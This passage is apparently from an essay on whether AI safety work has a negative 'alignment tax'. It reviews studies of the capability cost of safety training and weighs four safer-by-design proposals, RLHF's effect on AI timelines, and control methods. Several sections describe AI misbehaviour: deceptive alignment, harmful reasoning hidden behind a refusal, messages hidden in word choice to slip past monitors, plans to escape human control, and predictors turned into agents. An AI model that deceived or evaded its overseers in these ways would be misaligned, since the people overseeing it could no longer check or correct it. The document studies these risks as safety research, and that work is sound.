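Roughly two-thirds of respondents supported pausing or slowing AI, so at least some of them want AI to go slower but accept research that might speed it up. Berg and colleagues suggest this is because capability research is moving so fast that alignment researchers don't expect their own work to add much to it. Conjecture criticised the same defence, that someone else would have made the advance anyway. Even if a survey shows that many researchers accept this defence, that doesn't make it true.

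### Does safety training pay?

InstructGPT was an encouraging start, despite its losses on some public tests. The AI company Anthropic reported better results in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). According to a passage that AE Studio quotes from the paper, alignment training made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable. Anthropic could also combine this training with specialised training in coding or summarising without making either worse. Size can't be the whole explanation, since InstructGPT scored worse on some tests after its training even at 175 billion parameters.

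These results mix two kinds of training. Teaching a model to answer questions makes it more useful and perhaps more dangerous, while teaching it to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer and perhaps slightly less useful. A model that has had both will usually be more useful than one that has had neither, even if learning to refuse makes it less useful. Commenters on AE Studio's essay made this point about its claim that the finished GPT-4 is both more useful and more aligned than the raw version. One suspected that the model would have been at least as capable if the people rating answers had looked only for helpfulness.

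*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of refusals alone. The researchers took three openly available reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. All three had 32 billion parameters and came from the same original model. The researchers trained each one on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer answers, using two versions of the training data. In DirectRefusal, each answer was a short, fixed thought followed by a flat refusal. In SafeChain, long reasoning came before the answer. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a test of very hard science questions, followed by the percentage of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

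| Stage of training | s1.1 | DeepSeek | LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.4 / 16.7 | 40.4 / 16.7 | 40.4 / 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 58.6 / 60.4 | 55.6 / 50.7 | 49.5 / 29.5 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 35.4 / 0.8 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 34.9 / 1.2 |
| Then SafeChain | 51.5 / 30.8 | 54.6 / 42.1 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

Reasoning training made every model better at science and more likely to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated the harmful answers, but it cut s1.1's average accuracy on GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the model scored before any reasoning training. SafeChain halved the same model's harmful answers and lowered its accuracy by only seven points.

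The results for SafeChain vary a lot by model. The DeepSeek model lost about one point on GPQA and became somewhat safer, while LIMO lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek did well because a related model had written the SafeChain examples, so the examples resembled DeepSeek's own reasoning.

They conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training, but the experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight graphics processors, and neither dataset included ordinary reasoning problems to help the model retain its reasoning ability. Ouyang and colleagues had already shown that mixing in other training recovers much of the lost performance. The measure of harm is also so broad that it can count an answer to "what is the f word in Spanish?" as harmful. The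 experiment does show that careless safety training can greatly weaken a model's reasoning, and that training for capability can undo earlier safety training.

Researchers have since looked for safety methods that do less damage to capabilities. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, such as using safety examples with shorter reasoning, or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that such methods still slightly reduce performance. It describes a study by Lin and colleagues that found that RLHF damaged translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that merging models repaired the damage best. AE Studio listed a paper by Lin and colleagues on mitigating RLHF's alignment tax among ten examples of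 alignment as a competitive advantage. Going by the survey's description, it is better evidence for a small tax than for a negative one, where alignment improves capabilities.

The boldest recent claim comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who say that their method effectively eliminates the tax on models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. They define the tax as the fall in a model's reasoning score after safety training, and count any rise as zero, so a negative tax is impossible by definition. Their method compares two directions in which training could adjust the model's parameters: $g_s$, which improves safety, and $g_r$, which improves reasoning. If the two conflict, so that $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle < 0$, the method replaces $g_s$ with

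$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

This method removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. If the steps are small enough, safety training then does not reduce performance on the reasoning problems used in training.

This protection removes some of the safety training whenever the two goals conflict. If the directions are 150 degrees apart, only half the length of the safety adjustment remains. Sun and colleagues reduce this loss by choosing reasoning problems that conflict less with safety, and they report better safety than earlier methods achieved. Their method also needs other AI models to write the examples, draw up marking guidelines and grade the answers. A company using it has to pay for this extra work, which benchmarks don't count.

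A competent company can probably teach its models to refuse harmful requests without hurting their performance much. That supports Brady's claim that companies will willingly adopt some safety measures. The evidence for a negative tax is weaker, since the clearest gains come from training that also teaches the model to be useful. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb is also a small part of what alignment would require of a system more capable than the people checking it.

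### What good behaviour can hide

One commenter on AE Studio's essay thought that RLHF makes alignment worse, and that its commercial success is therefore a huge positive tax. RLHF trains models to avoid actions that people recognise as bad, so anyone who judges alignment by looking for bad actions will find fewer and conclude that things are going well, whether or not the deeper problem has changed. The model also earns more money, which encourages companies to build more AI. The commenter also pointed out that RLHF can train an AI to remove spambots or to be a more convincing spambot, and that the second is generally thought to be easier.

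*RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* takes a similar view, though it grants that someone else would probably have invented RLHF anyway.

AE Studio replied that current models are clearly better with RLHF than without it. By default, they don't tell users how to make anthrax. AE Studio considers catastrophic misuse a serious danger too, though the commenter doubted that it threatens human survival. AE Studio also denied that the success of RLHF means alignment is going well.

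The commenter is right that training on visible behaviour can hide a fault. Sun and colleagues describe a mild case, in which a reasoning model refuses a harmful request in its final answer but gives harmful details in its reasoning. The model would pass a test that checked only its final answer. Researchers could find this fault by reading the reasoning, but they might not be able to find others.

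There is less evidence that RLHF has made alignment researchers complacent. More than a year after ChatGPT's launch, respondents to AE Studio's survey generally did not think alignment research was on track to solve alignment. Investors and executives may have found the models' good behaviour more reassuring.

### Three things called a tax

A more damaging criticism of the essay is that people use "alignment tax" for at least three different quantities. A commenter set them out roughly as follows:

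- how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one;
- how much harder transformative AI is to build, on average, if it turns out safe than if nobody specifies whether it is safe or dangerous;
- how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI in general.

Suppose the quickest route to dangerous transformative AI takes 10 years and the quickest safe route takes 14, a safety gap of four years. If 80% of projects take the dangerous route, the average project needs 10.8 years, so a safe one needs 3.2 years more than average. Now suppose a new alignment technique makes AI more useful and shortens both routes by a year, so that dangerous AI arrives in nine years. The added usefulness is a negative tax in the last sense on the list, but the safe route still takes four years longer than the dangerous one and 3.2 years longer than average.

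A commercial technique could do better than this by changing which route people take. If it persuaded enough companies to switch that only 40% of projects took the dangerous route, a safe project would take 1.6 years longer than average, assuming the original times. That would be a real achievement, and it is what Brady and AE Studio hope for. But the quickest dangerous route would still be four years shorter, so a single reckless company could get there first. Preventing that would require either a technique that makes the safe route at least as quick as the dangerous one, or something other than the market to block the dangerous route.

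AE Studio largely accepted the distinction. It said it celebrates capability gains from alignment research only when a technique inherently improves safety and capability together, so that people who want the most capable AI abandon more dangerous methods. RLHF is a better example of improving both than of replacing dangerous methods, because the major labs used it to improve the kind of AI they were already building.

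## The case that some designs are safer for a stated reason

A windfall could do more for safety than RLHF did if it moved companies to a different kind of AI that is less dangerous. Candidates include AI that works in small steps people can check, and AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own.

Each candidate would also be a *capability gain*, an advance that lets AI do more or do the same more cheaply. Its supporters claim it is a *safer-by-design gain*, meaning a capability gain from a way of building AI that is less dangerous than the likely alternative at the same level of capability, for a reason stated in advance. The reason must be stated in advance because a company can nearly always find a reason afterwards to think its best-selling product is also the safest.

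Three questions make claims of this kind testable. Most supporters don't argue in exactly these terms, but a design that really is safer for a stated reason should have an answer to each:

- By what mechanism is the design safer?
- Is it safer than what companies would otherwise build at equal capability?
- If a competitor removes the safety feature, does the competitor lose capability?

Anyone who claims that a mechanism makes a design safer has to name a failure and explain how the design prevents it. Good behaviour in tests isn't enough, because it doesn't explain why the system should also behave well outside them.

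Designs have to be compared at equal capability because more capable systems tend to be more dangerous whatever their design. Suppose last year's system had a 1% chance of causing some disaster. This year a company can build a more capable system in the usual way, with a 5% chance, or an equally capable one in a new way, with a 2% chance. The new design is safer than the likely alternative, even though the risk has doubled since last year. That will do little to reassure someone who thinks nobody should be building systems this capable yet.

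Competition protects a safety feature if removing it would make the product less useful. A car is just as fast without seat belts, so manufacturers include them only because of law, custom or conscience. Brakes are different because a car without them is useless at speed, and no manufacturer would gain by leaving them out. The hope behind a negative alignment tax is that some AI safety features will be like brakes, in that AI systems would be less useful without them.

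### Splitting a task into steps people can check

Suppose someone asks an AI whether iron supplements would help them. Its developers could let it reach an answer by any means, ask users how good the answer was, and adjust the whole system to get higher ratings. This is outcome supervision. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the research organisation that developed Elicit, argue for process supervision, which rewards each step for being a sensible thing to do. For the iron question, their steps are roughly these:

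1. Clarify what the person wants to know, such as which kind of iron, for what benefit, and what would settle the decision.
2. Search for studies.
3. Ask of each study whether it addresses the question, whether the people in it were similar to the person asking, whether it was a randomised trial or a summary of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is low enough.
4. Discard every study that fails on any of these.
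5. Summarise what remains. If nothing remains, relax the question and search again.

A system like this can use a separate model for each job, such as turning the question into search terms or writing the summary. Its developers train each model only on examples or ratings of that job. Elicit bases the steps in its product on systematic reviews of research.

Splitting the task is called factored cognition. It differs from process supervision, though the two work well together. A developer can use process supervision without splitting the task, by rewarding every step in one model's long chain of thought. A system can also be split into parts and still be trained only on outcomes. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without studying human games, has three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training adjusts all three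 together to earn more reward, so nothing ensures that this network represents the game in a way a person could understand.

Process supervision leaves the system with no measure of success to cheat on. An AI trained on users' ratings might learn that people who ask about supplements like to hear that supplements work. In the split system, the model that decides whether a study was randomised gets feedback on that question only, so flattering the user doesn't improve its score. Ought's larger worry is about AI powerful enough to raise its score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If developers never train it on the score, training doesn't encourage it to do this. Small parts with narrow tasks also have less room to hide knowledge or plans from the people checking them.

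The main technical objection is that individually safe steps can be unsafe in combination. In the iron example, the last step allows the system to broaden the question when it finds no suitable studies. Widening the age range might be sensible, and so might including people with a slightly different condition. After four or five such changes, the system could accurately summarize evidence about people who are nothing like the person asking. Ordinary errors also accumulate. If a task has 20 steps, each step is correct 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer, the answer is right only about 67% of the time. A malicious user could also split a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless.

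Ought treats the choice of how to split a task as another subtask, which people can inspect like the rest. Someone could notice that the question had drifted and trace where it happened, which is much harder with a single network that outputs "yes, take iron". This is a good reply for tasks with twenty steps, but it is less convincing for tasks with a million, where no one can read everything. A commenter on the essay doubted that process-based systems remain easier to understand as they grow. They thought it might be easier to predict the failures of a system trained for one known outcome than those of a program with thousands of lines of human-written code. If so, people may do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome well.

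A system with a readable process looks safer than an equally capable one trained only on results, but equal capability can be hard to reach. Ought acknowledges that computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, which were replaced by end-to-end training (adjusting the whole system at once to improve its final result) and now perform much worse. The comparison favours process supervision more on tasks where nobody can observe the outcome in time to train on it. A developer can measure whether a video kept someone watching for half an hour, but can't wait thirty years to find out whether a policy worked, so it has to judge the reasoning behind the policy. If that is right, process supervision speeds up forecasting, policy analysis and alignment research more than it speeds up persuasion, which is the kind of uneven progress that differential technological development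 calls for.

The same distinction largely answers the question about removal. Ought admits that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any one metric. A competitor could train all the parts of the split system together to raise measured user satisfaction. The product would score better, but the parts would gradually lose their separate meanings. Where there is no outcome to measure, the competitor has nothing to train on and gains little.

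Ought hopes that advanced process-based systems could protect themselves by having one part review proposed changes and reject any that made the other parts harder to understand. A commenter asked why the owners would include such a reviewer when they would be under strong pressure to improve results. The commenter suggested that reusable parts might prevail because they are cheap. For example, one vision network could serve many kinds of robot arm, so each manufacturer would pay only a share of its training cost. This idea seems more promising because it gives companies a selfish reason to keep the parts separate.

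### Agents that write down their steps

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a goal, asks it for a step, carries out that step (by running a search or some code, for example), shows the model the result, and asks for the next step. AutoGPT, an early example, became popular in 2023 before it worked well. That year, Paul Christiano argued that such agents are "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems".

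One of his reasons is that the model's idea of what people would approve of affects every step. Suppose an agent's job is to increase a shop's sales. If developers trained it on sales figures, it might learn that fake reviews work. An agent that has only learned what sort of step a person would rate highly is more likely to propose a discount for past customers. Nobody has to define success as a number, so the agent has no number to cheat on. If it does propose fake reviews, it does so in plain language, so a person or another program can stop it.

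Christiano also points out that a modest model that takes notes, uses tools and works through a problem in stages may match a much larger one that answers immediately. He thinks the risk of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training because this serves some hidden aim, depends on the complexity of what developers train as a single piece. If so, reaching the same overall ability with a weaker model lowers the risk. He has long expected the safest route to very capable AI to start from weaker models that reason in visible steps and help train their successors.

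All this assumes that an agent's written reasoning is what produces its actions. But a model could choose an action internally and then write a respectable explanation for it. One critic of Christiano's argument predicted that written reasoning would become less faithful as models improved, partly because training that favours short answers encourages them to plan without writing anything down.

The best reply is that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, produces each word after a fixed number of internal stages. If a problem needs more successive steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Another participant argued that transformers still struggle to combine even two facts reliably without writing out intermediate steps, so long secret plans are unlikely. The critic answered that a model forced to respond at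 once will still solve most difficult problems, and that it needs visible reasoning only at the limit of its ability.

Both could be right. Planning to escape human control without getting caught will presumably stay near the limit of models' ability for a long time, so it should leave traces in their written reasoning, whereas a model can write a fake review without a plan. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about elaborate plots than about small misdeeds, and as models improve, they can do more without writing their reasoning down. A model might also hide information in its choice of words. Developers can make that harder by having a second model paraphrase each step before the first continues, which should destroy most hidden codes while keeping the plain meaning.

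Whether these agents are safer at equal capability depends on how they are improved. The critic expected companies to get better agents mainly by training them end to end on complicated tasks, and considered that one of the worst ways AI could develop. Such a system would still be a language-model agent, but it would lack most of the properties that Christiano relied on. Christiano revised his essay to clarify that his argument covered progress in organising the steps, not better ways of optimising the whole agent. This narrower claim seems reasonable, but a company can't use it to call its agent safer simply because the agent writes in English.

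A competitor would probably keep the agent's written reasoning, because it helps the model think. Christiano predicted that the gaps between a model's snap judgments, its written reasoning and its use of tools would keep widening, so an agent without these steps would fall further behind. But the competitor would drop the restraint in training and reward the agent for results, after which the text might no longer mean what it appears to mean. Christiano guessed that such training would add at most a little to performance, probably less than RLHF did, while his critic thought it would add a lot. The more it adds, the more reason a competitor has to drop the restraint.

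Even so, Christiano thought that better agents would attract more investment in AI, and he guessed only tentatively that improving them was good on balance. He strongly discouraged people from working on such improvements to make AI safer, because capability researchers would find them anyway.

### A predictor without goals

The two proposals above try to make an AI's actions easier to check. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would prefer that the most powerful AI not act at all. Their design, Scientist AI, is meant to understand the world and give the probability that an answer is correct, without having any goals.

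According to the Scientist AI proposal, dangerous agency needs three things: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Someone with locked-in syndrome can be highly intelligent but unable to act. A chess program has a goal because it is built to prefer winning to losing. A program trained to give accurate probabilities that a photograph shows a cat has no such preference, because its training doesn't favor cats over dogs. It would have a preference if its developers counted mistakes about cats twice as heavily as other mistakes. Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals and to affect the world only through its probabilities.

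The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Each theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and if it is short. In symbols, if $T$ is a theory, $D$ is the data and $\ell(T)$ is the number of bits needed to write the theory down, then

$$P(T \mid D) \;\propto\; 2^{-\ell(T)}\, P(D \mid T)$$

To answer a question, the inference machine averages the predictions of all the theories according to their weights:

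$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

Here $X$ is the question with its context, and $Y$ is a possible answer. Suppose two theories about a new drug explain the evidence equally well and are equally short. One implies that the drug is harmless, and the other that it has a 20% chance of damaging a patient's liver. Averaging the two predictions gives a 10% chance of damage. A network trained in the usual way could learn the first theory and predict no danger, because both theories would have performed equally well in training.

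The design also separates what people write from what is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, including text by people who were lying or mistaken. Scientist AI would treat each sentence as the observation that somebody wrote it, then estimate whether it was true and why the person wrote it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a more recent version, in which developers would label the training data with its sources and contexts for this purpose. They would also use "consequence-invariant" training, which is meant never to reward the system for what its predictions cause people to do.

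A company could use the predictor to check a more dangerous agent. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to deploy a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a separate program compares these estimates with fixed safety limits. The program then allows the patch, sends it to a person for approval, or blocks it and switches to a safer option.

An unwanted goal could still develop somewhere in the system. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because a theory containing hidden instructions would be longer. Ten extra bits would reduce the theory's weight by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. But this penalty applies to the theories that the network writes, and doesn't directly apply to a goal inside the network itself. For that case they rely on a weaker argument, that a network short of computing power would lose accuracy if it used any of it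 for a secret plan. They say that the threat needs more research.

#### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues themselves describe the simplest way to defeat the design. A user asks the system what someone with a certain goal would do next, does it, reports the result, and asks again. A short program could automate this loop. The predictor hasn't changed, but together with the program it forms an agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that even without such a loop, a question-answering system in a persistent world is an agent whose actions are its answers.

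Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose everyone reads an AI's forecast of whether a bank will collapse. If it gives a 90% chance, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. If it gives 5%, they stay calm and the bank probably survives. Both forecasts could be accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the AI should give. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) starts from this problem and describes a design that reports a set of possible answers, so the system never has to choose between them.

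Bengio and colleagues instead propose asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. The system then can't use the forecast to steer events, but the answer may be less useful. It might give a bank a 5% chance of failing if customers never hear the forecast, which is of little help to a regulator deciding whether to publish it. They therefore suggest that a second copy of the system estimate the effects of releasing the first one's answer. They would also give the system no memory between questions and have it refuse questions with contradictory or nearly impossible premises, because almost any answer can count as correct when the premise has a probability of zero.

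*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) responds to the concern about the loop by proposing to keep any agency in ordinary program code that people can audit, while the predictor remains without goals. The complete system could still run searches and look things up. This would be an improvement over a goal hidden in billions of parameters, because an auditor can read the instruction "maximise profits" and object to it. Auditing doesn't help if the code's owner wants the system to follow that instruction. Bengio and colleagues accept that preventing deliberate misuse will also take laws and treaties.

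A working Scientist AI would probably be much safer than an equally capable agent trained to maximise rewards, but it is unclear whether one can be built. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers had tried the key methods only on short, specialised theories that a network much smaller than the leading language models could produce. Their short-term plan is to adapt an existing language model as a safety check, which is easier but weaker, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. An agent with this check should be safer than the same agent without it, unless its owner gives it more freedom because of the check.

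A competitor who removed the predictor's honesty would make its predictions worse, but one who removed the restriction on acting would probably gain. *From AGI to ASI* expects economic pressure to push systems towards autonomy, because having a person approve each step slows the work down. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* answers that a non-agentic predictor needn't fall behind, because the code around it can act. But it only sketches this answer and leaves the design of a full agent of this kind for later work.

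### A proof before every action

Engineers don't usually rely on tests alone for bridges and aircraft. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. The failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory better. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want something similar for AI. They note that OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

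Their approach needs a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order:

- The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease.
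- The specification rules out sequences that could help to make pathogens or toxic substances.
- The verifier has to establish that the risk from a proposed sequence is below a conservative limit before the machine makes it.

The AI that designs the sequences can be a black box, and might even be trying to cause harm, because nothing it proposes is accepted without a valid proof. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, so a very capable but untrustworthy AI can search for proofs, and a program of a few hundred lines, which people can read in full, can check them.

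Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. A weak world model is a simulator that nobody can see inside, while a stronger one consists of cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited. A weak specification relies on the intuitions of a panel of judges. The strongest would capture everything people might want in every situation, which is probably impossible to write. Verification ranges from informal testing to proofs short enough for people to follow. Only the top three grades of verification, which put a definite limit on what could still go wrong, count as strong guarantees.

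A safety proof is only as reliable as its world model. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Over 1,000 steps, that bound is about 37% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand and about 90% if it is one in ten thousand. An AI that acts for a long time therefore needs an extremely accurate model or frequent checks, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long a system may run before someone verifies it again.

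They also argue that if AI is dangerous enough to need an accurate model of the world, such a model must be possible, since an AI that can carry out a complicated plan for taking over has to predict the world well. But people might not be able to read the model inside the AI's network. An AI could then be dangerous for years before people had a model they could use in a proof.

#### When the specification is wrong

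The more basic objection is that the AI can satisfy the specification and still do harm. Suppose the DNA machine's specification lists every known pathogen. An AI designs a new one that isn't on the list, the verifier correctly proves that the sequence meets the specification, and the machine makes it. The better an AI is at searching, the more likely it is to find a gap like this. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being useful once people or machines aim for it.

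One reply is to write specifications that demand more than safety requires. For example, a specification could limit the machine to sequences that closely resemble ones known to be harmless, though this would probably block many new medicines along with the new pathogen. Another reply is to write specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more. A system told to keep the risk below one in a million can stop when it gets there, unlike one told to maximize a score.

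Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't fix a wrong specification, and the word "guaranteed" could give people too much confidence. The advantage of a written specification is that regulators and other outsiders can look for gaps in it before the AI exploits them.

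*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that any program that examines AI agents and always outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" is wrong about at least one agent. For any such program, one can construct an agent that runs the program on itself and then does the opposite of what the output predicts.

This rules out a perfect judge of all possible agents, but guaranteed safe AI doesn't need one. A cautious verifier can label an agent "unsafe" whenever it has no proof of safety. If it labels the contrary agent "unsafe", the agent behaves safely, and the only error is a false alarm. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* objects that limiting a checker to certain agents just moves the problem, because someone has to decide which agents it works for. With proofs, no one has to decide that separately, because a system is allowed to run exactly when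 it comes with a valid proof. The practical worry is how many useful systems would never get one.

For narrow tasks, a system with a proof looks safer than an equally capable one that developers have only tested. For example, when developers translate old software into a safer programming language, computers can at least sometimes check that the new program does the same thing as the old one. Proving that a household robot will never harm anyone is far harder, because nobody has a precise definition of harm or an accurate model of a family. A general assistant may have no equally capable, provably safe version to compare it with.

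Removing the verifier usually makes a system more capable, because the system can then act without waiting for a proof, even when none is available. This gives developers a reason to remove it, unless the proof is part of what the customer is paying for. A power company that wants software without certain security flaws would have little use for a faster supplier who couldn't show that the flaws were absent. Dalrymple and colleagues add that much of the work comes at the start. Once researchers have good specifications and efficient verifiers, checking another system could take fairly little work, whereas thorough testing has to begin again for each new model. This would reduce the temptation to skip the proof but not remove it.

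### The four proposals side by side

All four proposals have a mechanism that could work, and the evidence for it is stronger for narrow tasks. But in each case a competitor could gain on at least some valuable tasks by dropping the restriction, most obviously on tasks where results are easy to measure or where acting without permission saves time.

| Proposal | By what mechanism is it safer? | Is it safer at equal capability? | Does a competitor lose capability by removing the safety feature? |
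|---|---|---|---|
| Factored cognition with process supervision | People check and reward each step, so training gives no reason to cheat on the final result | Probably, but end-to-end systems are more capable on many tasks | Yes where nobody can measure the outcome in time; usually no where they can |
| Language-model agents with readable steps | Human-like judgment shapes each step, the steps are visible, and a weaker model is enough | Probably, if the text reflects the real reasoning and developers don't train the whole agent on results | Yes if it removes the written steps; disputed if it keeps them and trains on results |
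| Scientist AI | The system estimates what is true and has no goals to pursue | Probably, if anyone can build it at that level; a checker based on an existing model offers less | Yes if it removes the honesty; probably no if it lets the system act |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Nothing takes effect without a proof that it meets a safety specification | Yes for some narrow tasks; unknown for general ones | Usually no, except where customers are paying for the proof |

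## Did earlier windfalls speed up AI?

Most of those designs are still plans or small products, so evidence on whether safety work speeds up AI has to come from work that companies have already used. RLHF is the largest case, and its defenders and critics have tried to estimate its effect.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Paul Christiano, who started working full-time at OpenAI in 2017, argues in a 2023 essay that his work on RLHF did little to speed up AI, because companies had a substitute that worked nearly as well. They could pay people to write good answers, train the model to imitate those answers, and patch the most obvious faults in cruder ways. RLHF would matter more to profits as models improved, but he thinks somebody else would have developed it by then.

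Christiano also points out that safety researchers are a small part of the field and mostly aren't trying to speed it up, so they probably account for little of its progress. Ordinary language researchers at Google invented the transformer. At OpenAI, Alec Radford introduced the pre-training behind the GPT models, and Christiano says that work had nothing to do with alignment either.

Christiano "wildly" guesses that his work from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

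The argument from the size of the field is the weakest part of this. A small team can matter a lot if it removes the one obstacle keeping a product off the market, and Christiano accepts that the details of a particular case can overturn his general expectation. The dispute is about whether RLHF was such a case.

### What $10 billion buys in weeks

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had been arguing for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. People had told him that if this were true, capability researchers would already be working on RLHF. After ChatGPT came out, he guessed in a comment on the essay that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, with the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

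Christiano thought this gave one product far too much credit. If ChatGPT deserved credit for $10 billion of investment, he argued, then so did GPT-3, the transformer, Google's early decision not to scale up its language models, and many other things, and the sum would far exceed the total being explained. He later conceded part of the point, because the effects of independent causes don't simply add up when some raise investment and others lower it. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since $\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$.

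Habryka then tried to show that $10 billion was a reasonable figure. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it varied by about 50% depending on the year, and that new products explained half of the variation. Products would then explain $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of that to reach $10 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but Habryka started with the $10 billion and checked whether the share it implied was believable, rather than deriving the figure from his guesses.

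Every dollar figure here is a guess. One commenter thought the totals were much too high, because four large technology companies investing $50 billion each would have to hire about 55,000 people apiece. The commenter guessed that the big companies' combined investment was closer to $50 billion. The most reliable number in the exchange is an outside estimate of ChatGPT's audience, which led Habryka to raise his estimate of its impact by half.

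When Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting AI investment, he said he could probably accept an estimated increase of $10 billion, or 2–5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that AGI would come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the money that ChatGPT drew in was three to five times as likely to speed up AGI as ordinary AI investment, since more of it went to companies trying to build AGI. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

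A rough calculation shows how much of the gap comes from that multiplier. Suppose the date of AGI depends only on the total spent on AI so far. A one-time extra $10 billion then brings AGI forward by the time it would take to spend $10 billion just before AGI arrives. If spending is instead 2–5% higher every year, and doubles annually, AGI arrives $\log_2(1+f)$ years sooner, where $f$ is the fractional increase. The same formula applied to Conjecture's graph of exponential growth.

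| Extra investment | Same effect as other AI money | Three times the effect | Five times the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion once, with spending still at its 2023 level | 1.0–2.6 weeks | 3.1–7.8 weeks | 5.2–13 weeks |
| 2–5% more every year, with spending doubling annually | 1.5–3.7 weeks | 4.4–10.5 weeks | 7.2–16.7 weeks |

Without the multiplier, both rows fall within Christiano's range. With a multiplier of five, a lasting increase gives almost exactly Habryka's estimate. So the two could agree about the $10 billion and still disagree by a factor of four or more because of the multiplier, which Habryka called a random guess. The figure in the first row also shrinks as spending grows. If the world is spending four times as much just before AGI arrives, an extra $10 billion saves less than five days.

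In Nate Soares's toy model, losing two years cut the chance of finishing alignment in time by 5 percentage points. At the same rate, losing one to four weeks would reduce it by 0.05 to 0.2 points, and losing 8 to 16 weeks would reduce it by 0.4 to 0.8. A technique that did much for alignment could plausibly make up for either loss.

Investors have become far more enthusiastic since that exchange. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that its rival Anthropic is days away from selling shares to the public. A valuation isn't the same as spending, but $10 billion now looks like a low estimate of ChatGPT's effect. This supports Habryka's view of the size of the boom, but it doesn't show that the boom needed ChatGPT. Christiano thought the public had underestimated language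 models and would soon have noticed anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano is right about what would have happened without ChatGPT, its release brought the boom forward by at most 15 weeks, and AGI by less, since researchers were already making progress before the money arrived. But OpenAI had used RLHF on GPT-4 too, so the 15-week limit applies only to the harm from releasing ChatGPT early, and inventing RLHF could have done more.

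### Whether imitation would have been good enough

The answer to that second question depends on how good the substitutes were. OpenAI had sold two versions of GPT-3.5 that allow a rough comparison. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF, including a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and that OpenAI could have had much the same success by training it on examples of good dialogue.

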